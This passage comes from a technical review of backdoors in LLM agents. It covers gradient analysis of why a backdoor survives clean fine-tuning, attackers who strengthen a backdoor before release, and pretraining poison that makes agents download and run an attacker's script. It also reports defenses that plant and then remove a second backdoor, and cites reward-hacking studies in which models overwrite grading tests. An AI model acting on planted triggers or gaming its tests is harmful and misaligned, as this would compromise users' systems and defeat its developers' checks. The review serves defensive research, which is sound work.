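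Let the backdoor loss be the average negative log-probability of the malicious action on triggered inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)\big]$$

It is close to zero when the model is almost certain to take the malicious action. Let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the gradient of this loss and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ the gradient of the developer's clean loss. One clean step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta G_{\mathrm{cl}}$. For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights, so

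$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top} G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

This is the approximation that Kurita and colleagues used for text classifiers, which Zhan and colleagues apply to malicious tool calls.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $G_{\mathrm{bd}} = (3, 4)$, $G_{\mathrm{cl}} = (2, -3)$, a learning rate of 0.001 and a backdoor loss of 0.020. The clean step lowers the first weight by 0.002 and raises the second by 0.003. The first change reduces the backdoor loss by 3 × 0.002 = 0.006, and the second increases it by 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. The backdoor loss therefore rises to 0.026, so the step weakens the backdoor.

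With different clean data, the gradient might be $(2, -1)$. The helpful change is the same size as before, but the harmful one adds only 0.004, so the backdoor loss falls to 0.018. The developer has slightly strengthened the backdoor without using any triggered examples.

A real model has billions of weights, and each contributes one product to the sum. A weight that clean training doesn't change contributes nothing, however much the backdoor depends on it. This fits the finding in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that backdoors last longer in a network's first layers, which ordinary fine-tuning changes less. It may also explain why Ye and colleagues' backdoors survived better in the part of a model that processes images than in the part that processes language.

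### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turn the two terms of the approximation into two measurements, which they call strength and gradient compatibility:

$$S = -\log\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}} + \epsilon\big), \qquad C = \frac{G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top} G_{\mathrm{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\mathrm{bd}} \rVert}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. Strength rises as the backdoor loss falls. Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient. The next clean step should strengthen the backdoor if compatibility is positive and weaken it if compatibility is negative. In the example, $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ has length 5, so compatibility is −6/5 = −1.2 with the first clean gradient and 2/5 = 0.4 with the second.

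Compatibility therefore depends on both the model and the fine-tuning data. A backdoor in a released model could weaken when one developer fine-tunes it and survive when another developer uses different data.

### Why ASR at release is a poor guide

The backdoored 7B agent had an ASR of 100% and a strength of 10.9 at release. That strength corresponds to a loss of $e^{-10.9}$, or about 0.00002, which means the agent had a roughly 99.998% probability of taking the malicious action when triggered. After clean SFT, its ASR fell to 20%.

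An agent that gives the malicious action a probability of 99% and one that gives it 99.998% can both have an ASR of 100%. Strength separates them because it is logarithmic. When the probability $p$ of the malicious action is close to 1, the loss is about $1-p$, so

$$S \approx -\log(1-p) \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Strength is then roughly the log-odds of the malicious action. As the model becomes more certain, the backdoor gradient shrinks about as fast as the loss. Other things being equal, a clean fine-tuning step therefore removes about as much strength from a strong backdoor as from a weaker one.

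On this reading, ASR could stay near 100% for a long time during clean training and then fall quickly, because a backdoor can lose much of its strength before its probability drops much. If training removes 10 units of strength, a backdoor that started at 14.3 still has 4.3, which means a probability of about 99%, and its ASR hardly changes. One that started at 10.9 has 0.9 left, and a little more training would push the probability below one half.

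Strength is also an imperfect measure. Zhan and colleagues calculated it on the attacker's own triggered examples, where the model is likely to be more certain than in unfamiliar code. It is also an average, so the backdoor is weaker in some contexts than in others. That may be why it failed in most test contexts but still worked in a fifth of them.

Conversely, a low ASR can understate how much of a backdoor remains, since a model may stop taking the malicious action but still recognize the trigger. Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in one agent's intermediate layers after a different kind of retraining had restored its normal behavior.

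### Testing the two factors

To test whether the factors matter, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored 7B agent, with strengths from about 2 to 16 and a wide range of compatibilities. They gave every variant the same clean SFT at least twice and compared variants that differed mainly in one factor.

Among variants with compatibility close to zero, ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength (12.8 to 13.0 in one group and 14.5 to 14.8 in the other), ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

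These tests used the earlier, overlapping data split, in which backdoors survived better, so the 23% and 95% figures do not predict results in the stricter setting. Zhan and colleagues also calculated compatibility from the data that the developer then trained on, which an attacker would not normally have. The tests therefore show that both factors are associated with survival, but not that an attacker could measure compatibility accurately in advance.

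### Strengthening a backdoor on purpose

An attacker can still estimate compatibility from similar data. In a second experiment, on the stricter split, Zhan and colleagues trained each backdoored model further before release to raise both factors. Their attacker knew what kind of work the developer's agent would do and which harness it would use, but never saw the developer's data, and used trajectories from other software-repair tasks instead.

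| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% |
| 7B | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% |
| 30B | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% |

Each arrow runs from the original backdoor to the strengthened one. The gains persisted through reinforcement learning, after which the strengthened 7B agent had an ASR of 76%. The developer would have seen little difference between the two agents in ordinary work. After SFT, the original 7B agent resolved 20 of 300 software issues and the strengthened one resolved 23. After reinforcement learning, both resolved 27.

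The strengthened 7B model was easier to spot before the developer trained it, and thorough testing at that stage might have revealed a problem. The model resolved about 3 issues, compared with 13 for the original backdoored model, and it took the malicious action on 5% of inputs without the trigger.

The 30B results show that strength and compatibility can't be used to rank how well backdoors survive across models. The strengthened 30B agent had the highest strength and compatibility in the table, yet its ASR after SFT was half that of the 7B agent. One possible reason is that gradient length depends on the model, so a compatibility of 0.02 may not mean the same thing in two networks. Strength also describes only the start of training, and a larger model may lose it faster.

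Zhan and colleagues made three more versions of the 7B backdoor, each omitting one part of the strengthening method. One had a slightly positive compatibility of 0.006 but a strength of only 5.5, and its ASR after clean SFT was 5%. Favorable gradients at release are evidently not enough for a weak backdoor to survive clean SFT.

The other two versions misfired, taking the malicious action on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. Clean SFT brought their ASR to zero within the first pass through the data, or about 625 updates. Both also had negative compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues caution that the test doesn't separate the effect of compatibility from the effect of misfiring.

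Misfiring looks like the better explanation for at least one of them. That backdoor's compatibility was −0.058, slightly more favorable than the original's −0.079, and its strength was 9.3, not far below the original's 10.9. Yet the original kept an ASR of 20%. When a backdoor acts without its trigger, every clean trajectory shows a normal action where the model would have taken the malicious one, so training corrects the model directly. An attacker who wants a backdoor to last therefore has a reason to make it selective, besides avoiding notice.

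### Related evidence from ordinary language models

Research on models that are not agents also supports the idea that aligned gradients protect a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that classify the sentiment of a text and refuse to answer when triggered. In the paper's method, P-Trojan, the attacker looks for a trigger whose backdoor gradient resembles the gradient of the ordinary task, then plants the backdoor with standard SFT.

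A simulated developer first retrained each model on clean sentiment data, then on programming and mathematics data mixed with some sentiment examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| How the attacker made the backdoor | At release | After sentiment data | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
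| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of these backdoors worked perfectly at release, but clean training nearly removed one and left the other intact. The edited backdoor worked only about half the time at release, yet clean training barely weakened it. This is further evidence that ASR at release is a poor predictor of persistence.

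Cui and colleagues measured gradient similarity in one comparison, where 1 means two gradients point in the same direction. A backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, while a P-Trojan backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. Two backdoors can't establish a trend, but the difference is in the expected direction.

A weaker effect from the later training is unlikely to explain why the P-Trojan backdoor survived. The P-Trojan model in the table did learn less mathematics than the others, answering 41% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54% to 55% for the models with other backdoors. But when the developer trained on programming and mathematics first, the model reached 57% in mathematics and its ASR was still 99%.

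Preserving a model's existing skills can also preserve the backdoor. When the second stage included the sentiment examples, P-Trojan's attack success rate (ASR) was 100% and sentiment accuracy was 88%. Without them, ASR fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. Freezing part of the network also kept ASR at 100%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, down from 46%. If the backdoor's gradient resembles that of an ordinary skill, a developer who protects the skill may also protect the backdoor.

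Zhan and colleagues tried a P-Trojan trigger on their 7B agent, again with the earlier data split. After clean SFT, its ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for the original trigger. With 100 test cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Strengthening the model while keeping the original trigger gave an ASR of 80%, and combining the two methods gave 100%. The evidence that a well-chosen trigger alone protects a backdoor is thus much weaker for agents than for sentiment classifiers.

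### What the approximation leaves out

The gradient account describes one small step, but the developer in these experiments takes 3,000. Both gradients change during those steps, so a backdoor that is compatible with clean training at release may no longer be compatible a hundred updates later.

The strength test shows this limit. Compatibility was near zero, so the approximation predicts that a clean step barely changes the backdoor loss, whether the backdoor is strong or weak. Yet the weakest variants lost most of their ASR. Something that the initial gradients don't capture must have weakened them, and the stronger backdoors could weaken further before failing.

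Larger steps also make the approximation less accurate, because its error grows with the square of the learning rate. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar one-step limit on forgetting for image-text models, and its guarantee requires a small enough learning rate and aligned gradients. In Kurita and colleagues' sentiment test, raising the learning rate alone cut the attack's success rate to 65%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The higher rate also moves the weights further, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the approximation becoming less accurate.

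Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they separated strength from compatibility only approximately. Both depend on the same weights, so changing a model to adjust one can also alter the other, along with properties that nobody measured. They also tested only one harness and one malicious action. The results support a link between the two factors and survival, but do not show how much each contributes on its own.

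The account doesn't extend to reinforcement learning either, because compatibility with recorded trajectories doesn't indicate which way updates based on reward will push.

### Can it explain the earlier agent studies?

Neither Boisvert and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured strength or compatibility, so we can't attribute the high survival they found to either factor. But the approximation also includes the learning rate, so we can use the large differences in training intensity between these studies to roughly estimate how much strength the backdoors lost.

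If the 7B software-repair agent lost all 10.9 units of its strength steadily over 3,000 updates, and other agents lose strength in proportion to their learning rate times number of updates, then the longest clean run on τ-Bench would have removed about 0.02 units and the WebArena run between 0.5 and 1. Even if the software-repair agent lost everything in the first fifth of its training, the figures would be only about 0.1 for τ-Bench and 2.5 to 5 for WebArena. In every case, a backdoor that began with a strength near 11 would have kept an ASR close to 100%, which is what Boisvert and colleagues observed on WebArena and nearly what they observed on τ-Bench.

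The calculation assumes that the backdoors began about equally strong and that the clean gradients worked against them about equally, but neither is certain. Boisvert and colleagues made up to five passes through their poisoned τ-Bench data, so the model trained on triggered examples about 10,000 times, compared with 4,000 in the software-repair experiment. But their learning rate was a fifth as high, so it isn't clear which backdoor was stronger. The WebArena agent's familiarity with its clean data would also have made the clean gradients smaller, and the backdoor more likely to survive than the calculation suggests.

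For Wang and colleagues' agents even this rough estimate is impossible without the missing training settings.

Measuring the strength of the τ-Bench backdoors before and after clean training would test this explanation without requiring a new attack. If their strength hardly changed, they survived because the training schedule was mild. If it fell by several units while ASR stayed above 90%, they survived because they were strong to begin with, and longer training might have removed them.

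## What if the poison enters during pretraining?

A backdoor can enter a model through the web text it learns from during pretraining, survive all the developer's clean training and work in the finished agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed this for models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its headline attack success rate was about 92%, but a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious action. In single attempts the rate was about 51%, and with a different trigger it was about 2%.

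In the experiments described so far, the attacker supplied either fine-tuning data or a backdoored model. An attacker can poison pretraining without supplying either, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of public text, and anyone who publishes on the web may contribute to that text. The developer then uses clean data to turn the model into an agent, so the backdoor has to survive all the training that follows pretraining.

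### Earlier experiments measured text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024; a different team from Zhan and colleagues) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison in the form of dialogues. They then applied clean SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one.

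Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks survived. In the strongest, a trigger made the finished chatbot produce gibberish, and in some models it did so on every prompt. The effect was still clear when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A second trigger made the model repeat its private instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made the model favor a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth, a trigger for answering harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn coherent harmful answers.

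In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, while 100 were not. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents evidently mattered more than their share of the data.

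*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites this study as evidence that such backdoors survive SFT and DPO, but Souly and colleagues say they did not test this. They tested only further clean pretraining, on a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The ASR declined slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps. The ASR of three versions of the backdoor started near 100% but declined by different amounts, so here too the initial ASR was a poor predictor of persistence.

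Neither study tested actions. Anthropic, which took part in the second study, cautions in its summary that more complex behavior, such as writing backdoored code, may not follow the same pattern. In text experiments, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025, *Winter Soldier*) made models learn secret responses to secret prompts, even though neither appeared in the training text.

### From poisoned text to a working agent

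*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extended this work to agents that write terminal commands. The researchers used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. The researchers then applied clean SFT, DPO and GRPO.

The malicious action was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so even a fixed command lets them control what runs on the user's machine. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The other was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads.

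The table shows the ASR of the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | What counts as a success | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | A single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Any of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
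| Rare string | A single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Unlike in the earlier experiments, clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers explain that a freshly pretrained model can continue a document but has not learned the format in which a user makes a request and an agent answers with a command. It may associate the trigger with the malicious command but rarely write that command in reply until SFT teaches it the format.

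One run doesn't fit this explanation well. Its ASR with the file path was already 85% before SFT, compared with about 1% and 4% in the other two runs, so some models can evidently act on the association without any agent training.

The agent did not exist before SFT, so there is no meaningful starting ASR for measuring how much of the backdoor survived that stage. SFT may have weakened the association while teaching the model to act on it. On the gradient account, learning to answer requests with commands could push the weights in a direction that also favors the malicious command.

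The researchers ran the clean SFT for five passes through about 144,000 examples, or roughly 11,000 updates. A weight could move by at most roughly 0.45, three times the figure for Zhan and colleagues' software-repair agents. Light training therefore can't explain why this backdoor worked afterwards, though it might for the customer-service agents.

DPO was a much weaker test. It ran for only about 220 updates at a very low learning rate, on data about the safety of chatbot answers. GRPO considerably improved the agents' ordinary command-writing, so the steady ASR at that stage is better evidence of persistence. But as in the earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, the training tasks were ordinary ones that did nothing to discourage the agents' response to the trigger.

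Testing normal performance would not have exposed the backdoor. After GRPO, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent. They matched the whole reference command in 11.5% of tests, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

### One attempt or thirty-two?

The chance of at least one malicious action grows with repeated attempts, just as it does with repeated encounters with a trigger. If the attempts are independent, an agent that takes the malicious action 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.28$ chance of taking it at least once in 32 attempts, so it would score about 28% on the paper's main measure. The researchers chose this measure because an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success.

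The measure is based on 32 attempts at the same prompt, however, and some prompts set off the backdoor much more easily than others. With the rare string, the final single-attempt rate was 1.8%. If every prompt had that rate, 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, the agent took the malicious action in about 17% of attempts on average.

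A user who makes one request therefore has a 1.8% chance of running the attacker's script. If 32 users each make a different request, the chance that at least one of them runs it is about 44%, assuming their requests resemble the test prompts. The published 10.5% applies only when an attacker can make the agent try the same request repeatedly.

The single-attempt figures are also the ones to compare with the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured after clean SFT, although their agents always chose the most probable output and these agents sampled at random. By that comparison, the file-path backdoor was stronger than those that remained in the software-repair agents, and the rare-string backdoor was weaker.

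### Does the trigger explain the difference?

The two tests differed in more than the trigger, which may partly explain why the file path looks far more dangerous than the rare string. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up. In one published example, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed. The researchers had excluded download and install requests from these tasks because such requests might themselves act as triggers.

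Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command in either test, so the poison clearly caused the behavior. It is less clear that the company's name was necessary. The malicious command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts in the trigger-free tests, but those tests used a standard set of terminal tasks and the rare-string tasks without the string. The paper reports no test on setup requests containing other companies' paths.

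After SFT, the backdoor worked about equally well on paths absent from the poison, with an ASR over 32 attempts of 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the general pattern of a path containing the company's name. But the same result would also occur if the model responded to setup requests of any kind, which would make the backdoor less selective and easier for a developer to discover by accident.

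### Stated rules and demonstrations

The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. One version demonstrated the backdoor in dialogues, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The other stated in ordinary prose, as a routine technical fact, that the trigger calls for the malicious command. Each made up 0.1% of the tokens. The figures below are for the 4-billion-parameter agent after GRPO.

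| Trigger | What counts as a success | Stated rules | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Any of 32 attempts | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| File path | A single attempt | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Any of 32 attempts | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers hypothesize that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, while stated rules teach a belief. Clean SFT can overwrite the pattern because it contains thousands of dialogues in which the agent responds normally. But those dialogues never contradict the belief, and the agent can draw on it when choosing a command.

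Other research supports part of this. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a chatbot on demonstrations of refusing to give medical advice, and on statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements influenced the model even though they conflicted with the demonstrations. But the effect was equivalent to raising the probability of giving advice from 1% to 3%, and in a separate test it grew little from models with 330 million parameters to models with 175 billion.

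In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that describe an AI gaming its tasks but contain no examples of it doing so. In their largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Realistic later training brought the most blatant form, overwriting the tests that grade a program, back to or near zero. Some milder effects persisted but were much weaker. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, though not always, implants genuine beliefs.

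These studies make it plausible that a model can act on a rule it has only read about. The effects were smaller and less durable than those in the 4-billion-parameter agent, perhaps because the studies tried to change broad tendencies instead of linking a narrow situation to one fixed command.

A simpler explanation is that the model memorized the link between trigger and command, and prose made that link easier to apply in new contexts. The prose documents varied more in style than the dialogues, which may have helped. The dialogues also used a different format from the one the agent later learned. The comparison measured only how often each agent wrote the command, so it cannot distinguish a belief from a memory that generalized well.

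### Model size and the amount of poison

Larger models had stronger backdoors in the main experiments. The table gives the results for stated rules after GRPO, with the range over three training runs in brackets.

| Model | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
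| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

For the file path, the largest model's worst run scored higher than the middle model's best run. The ranges for the rare string overlap, so that trend is less certain. The researchers suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three model sizes, all small by current standards, are weak evidence for that prediction.

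Research on text has found a different pattern. Before any post-training, the gibberish backdoors of Souly and colleagues worked about equally well at every model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect after SFT was smaller in larger models. Their poison made models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters prefer one brand to another. Before SFT, the highest dose raised that preference by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After SFT, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

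Their results also differ on the form of the poison. Text without dialogue labels had no remaining effect in the largest model, while labeled dialogues still had a small one. But the unlabeled text was still a question followed by an answer, so it was closer to a demonstration than to a stated rule. It also shifted a general preference and had no trigger. The two studies are compatible, and together they show that larger models don't always retain more of their pretraining poison.

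*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also tested smaller doses of stated rules. Each result comes from a single training run and uses the rare string. The number of documents in the first row follows from the dose in the second.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | ASR after GRPO, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
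| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |

The backdoor did not quite disappear at 0.0005%. With the trigger, the agent wrote the malicious command in 0.07% of single attempts, and it never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. The apparent rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is about six prompts in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

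The last row is harder to reconcile with the main results. This 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher ASR than any of the three main runs of that size, despite receiving a tenth as many poisoned documents. Its ASR was also far higher than that of the 4-billion-parameter model that received the same number of documents. The shorter pretraining may have mattered, or this may have been an unusual run. Single runs can't establish how the dose or the model's size affects persistence.

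None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor after clean training, at any size or with either trigger. The same number was enough to make Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, but they skipped post-training. It is therefore unclear whether the malicious action was harder to learn or the later training removed it.

### Limits of the experiment

The tests used simple agents that gave one reply to one request. The researchers searched each reply for the malicious command but did not run it. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the file path, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string, would have worked if pasted into a terminal. Real agents work through many steps, and nobody has tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives training on long trajectories like those Zhan and colleagues used.

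The malicious action was also a fixed command that the model could memorize. A coding agent that inserts a different hidden flaw into each program would have to adapt its action to what it reads, and the experiment does not show that pretraining poison can teach this. Commercial developers often train on selected high-quality text between pretraining and SFT, and the effect of this extra stage on such backdoors is unknown.

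An attacker would also have to get the poison into the data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a web page would reach a training set. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%. The researchers simulated the process instead of posting on real sites, so defenses against automated comments could make the true figure lower.

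At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to end up with 250 poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The 500,000 or so documents behind the 92.7% result would require attempts on about 370 million pages. An attacker who controlled whole websites might need far fewer attempts, but the strongest agent backdoor still requires much more poison than one might expect from the gibberish experiments.

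## What can a defender do without knowing the trigger?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can remove many backdoors from an agent but cannot be sure of having removed a particular one. In the removal method with the most evidence on agents, the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then trains it away. In 100 tests by Huang and colleagues, planting the second backdoor erased the original 56 times, and training the second one away erased the original in most of the other tests. Detection is less advanced, since the detectors tried on agents raised too many false alarms, needed examples of the trigger or were tested against only one malicious action. A defender can also limit what the agent can do, which reduces the harm even if nobody finds the backdoor.

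### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Huang and colleagues study a method called decontamination, in which the defender trains the model on examples containing the defender's own trigger. Ordinary clean fine-tuning uses no triggered examples. The hope is that the defender's backdoor and the attacker's share enough of the network that removing the first also disables the second.

In one experiment, the attacker trained an agent to transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of network addresses. The defender, who knew neither the trigger nor the action, then trained the agent to leak a file when the user wrote in a formal style, a step called defensive poisoning. Next, the defender trained the agent on formal requests in which it did only what the user asked. When the researchers then tested requests from the original range of addresses, the agent responded normally.

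The third phase has two variants. In one, the agent learns to ignore the trigger and do the task. In the other, it learns to say that it has noticed the trigger, decline the malicious action and then do the task.

The paper's introduction describes the defender's backdoor as producing a benign response, but in the experiments both backdoors used actions from the same list of seven, nearly all of them plainly harmful, such as deleting files or changing a password. A real defender would prefer a harmless action, because the agent carries the defender's backdoor until the third phase removes it. These experiments don't show whether a harmless action would work as well.

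### How often did the first step work?

The experiments used Qwen3-8B in AgentDyn, a simulated environment with banking, office and everyday tasks. The researchers sampled pairs of backdoors at random and kept 115 in which the attacker's and defender's backdoors had different triggers and different actions. The poisoned trajectories also taught the agent to write a set phrase naming the type of trigger it had noticed, so the researchers could count how often it recognized a trigger separately from how often it acted on it.

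| Outcome after defensive poisoning | Original trigger now leads to | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action in under 5% of tasks, trigger mostly unrecognized | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action in at most 5% of tasks, trigger still recognized | 19 |
| Partly survived | Original action at a reduced rate | 10 |
| Persisted | Original action in at least half of tasks | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | — | 15 |

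Defensive poisoning erased about 56% of the original backdoors and left about 44% detectable in the 100 pairs where the second backdoor installed. The paper gives these percentages for all 115 experiments, but the 44 pairs in which the original backdoor remained detectable (19 + 10 + 15) are only 38% of 115. If none of the original backdoors disappeared in the other 15 pairs, the erasure rate across all attempts was 49%. A defender could at least notice a failed installation and try again.

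Rerouting means the original trigger now sets off the defender's action. In one rerouted pair, the original backdoor leaked a file when the request was in Chinese, and the defender's backdoor transferred money when the request was in Japanese. A complete takeover would make a Chinese request set off the transfer.

The count of 19 overstates how often this happened because it includes every agent that still recognized the original trigger but no longer took the original action. Only eight of the 19 took the defender's action at least half the time when given the original trigger. Conversely, some agents in the "erased" group no longer announced the original trigger but still responded to it with the defender's action. A defender who stopped after the first step could therefore have replaced one harmful response with another.

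The evidence that backdoors were "erased" is also limited because most of the rates come from only 16, 26 or 40 tasks. If an agent never takes the malicious action in 16 tasks, its true attack success rate (ASR) could still be as high as about 21%. For 40 tasks, the limit is about 9%. Some "erased" backdoors could therefore be as active as those that survived clean fine-tuning in the software-repair agents, where ASR was 7% to 20%.

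It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the second backdoor, because Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same backdoored agents given an equal amount of clean training. If their datasets were about the same size in each phase, defensive poisoning took roughly 2,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00003. Each weight could then move by at most about 0.06, which is more than a third of the limit for the software-repair agents and at least four times the limit for the WebArena agent. Clean training of that intensity might have weakened many of these backdoors by itself.

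A backdoor's survival may also depend on how the attacker made the training data. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived with an ASR of 54% to 77% and rebuilt them with trajectories from a different teacher model. The new versions worked perfectly at first, but defensive poisoning erased four of them. However, the researchers chose these five because they had survived unusually well, so some might have survived less well in a second run even with the original teacher.

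### Triggers of the same type

When the two triggers were of the same type, defensive poisoning always erased or rerouted the original backdoor. The menu contained three locations, four languages, one range of network addresses, and one writing style, so every same-type pair consisted of two locations or two languages.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the announcement phrase, which is the same for every trigger of one type. The attacker trains the agent to follow the phrase with one action, and the defender's training replaces that action with another. The defender's action replaced the attacker's in six of the ten rerouted pairs with the same trigger type and in two of the nine with different types.

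A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce its trigger, let alone in the defender's words, so the finding might not hold for backdoors built in other ways. A defender might still plant one backdoor of each plausible type, but the experiments did not test this, and the list of types would be long. Every trigger in the study was in the user's request or in the instructions that describe the user, whereas several earlier experiments put triggers in web pages, tool results or code.

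### Training the second backdoor away

The third phase removed the defender's own backdoor almost completely. In 37 of 40 runs, its trigger no longer produced the malicious action, and in the other three it produced the action 1% to 2% of the time.

The original backdoor usually disappeared as well. Its ASR was below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs in which the agent learned to ignore the defender's trigger, and in 14 of the 18 in which it learned to recognize the trigger and refuse. A gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so it is weak evidence that learning to ignore the trigger works better. The researchers note that original backdoors that had not survived the first step are overrepresented in these 40 runs, making them an easier sample than the full set.

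Performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points in the runs that taught the agent to ignore the trigger. The original Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the setting, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much a highly capable agent's performance would fall.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. Huang and colleagues tested defensive poisoning on models trained with two, three or four backdoors. The defense erased the original backdoor in 28 of 78 combinations of an original backdoor and a defender's backdoor, or 36%, compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened.

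The third phase still worked well. After the defender's backdoor was trained away, the original backdoors had an ASR below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

The researchers also considered a defender who had discovered one of the original triggers, as might happen after an incident. The defender trained the agent to ignore that trigger, and the researchers then tested the agent on all the other triggers.

| Backdoors in the model | Models | Other backdoors cleared |
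|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |
| All | 9 | 52 of 60 |

The failures were concentrated in models whose known trigger was the range of network addresses. One of these models still transferred money every time a request arrived in French, even after it was trained against the known trigger. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor therefore has good reason to expect that any others are gone too, but cannot tell whether their model is an exception.

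### Why would one removal affect another?

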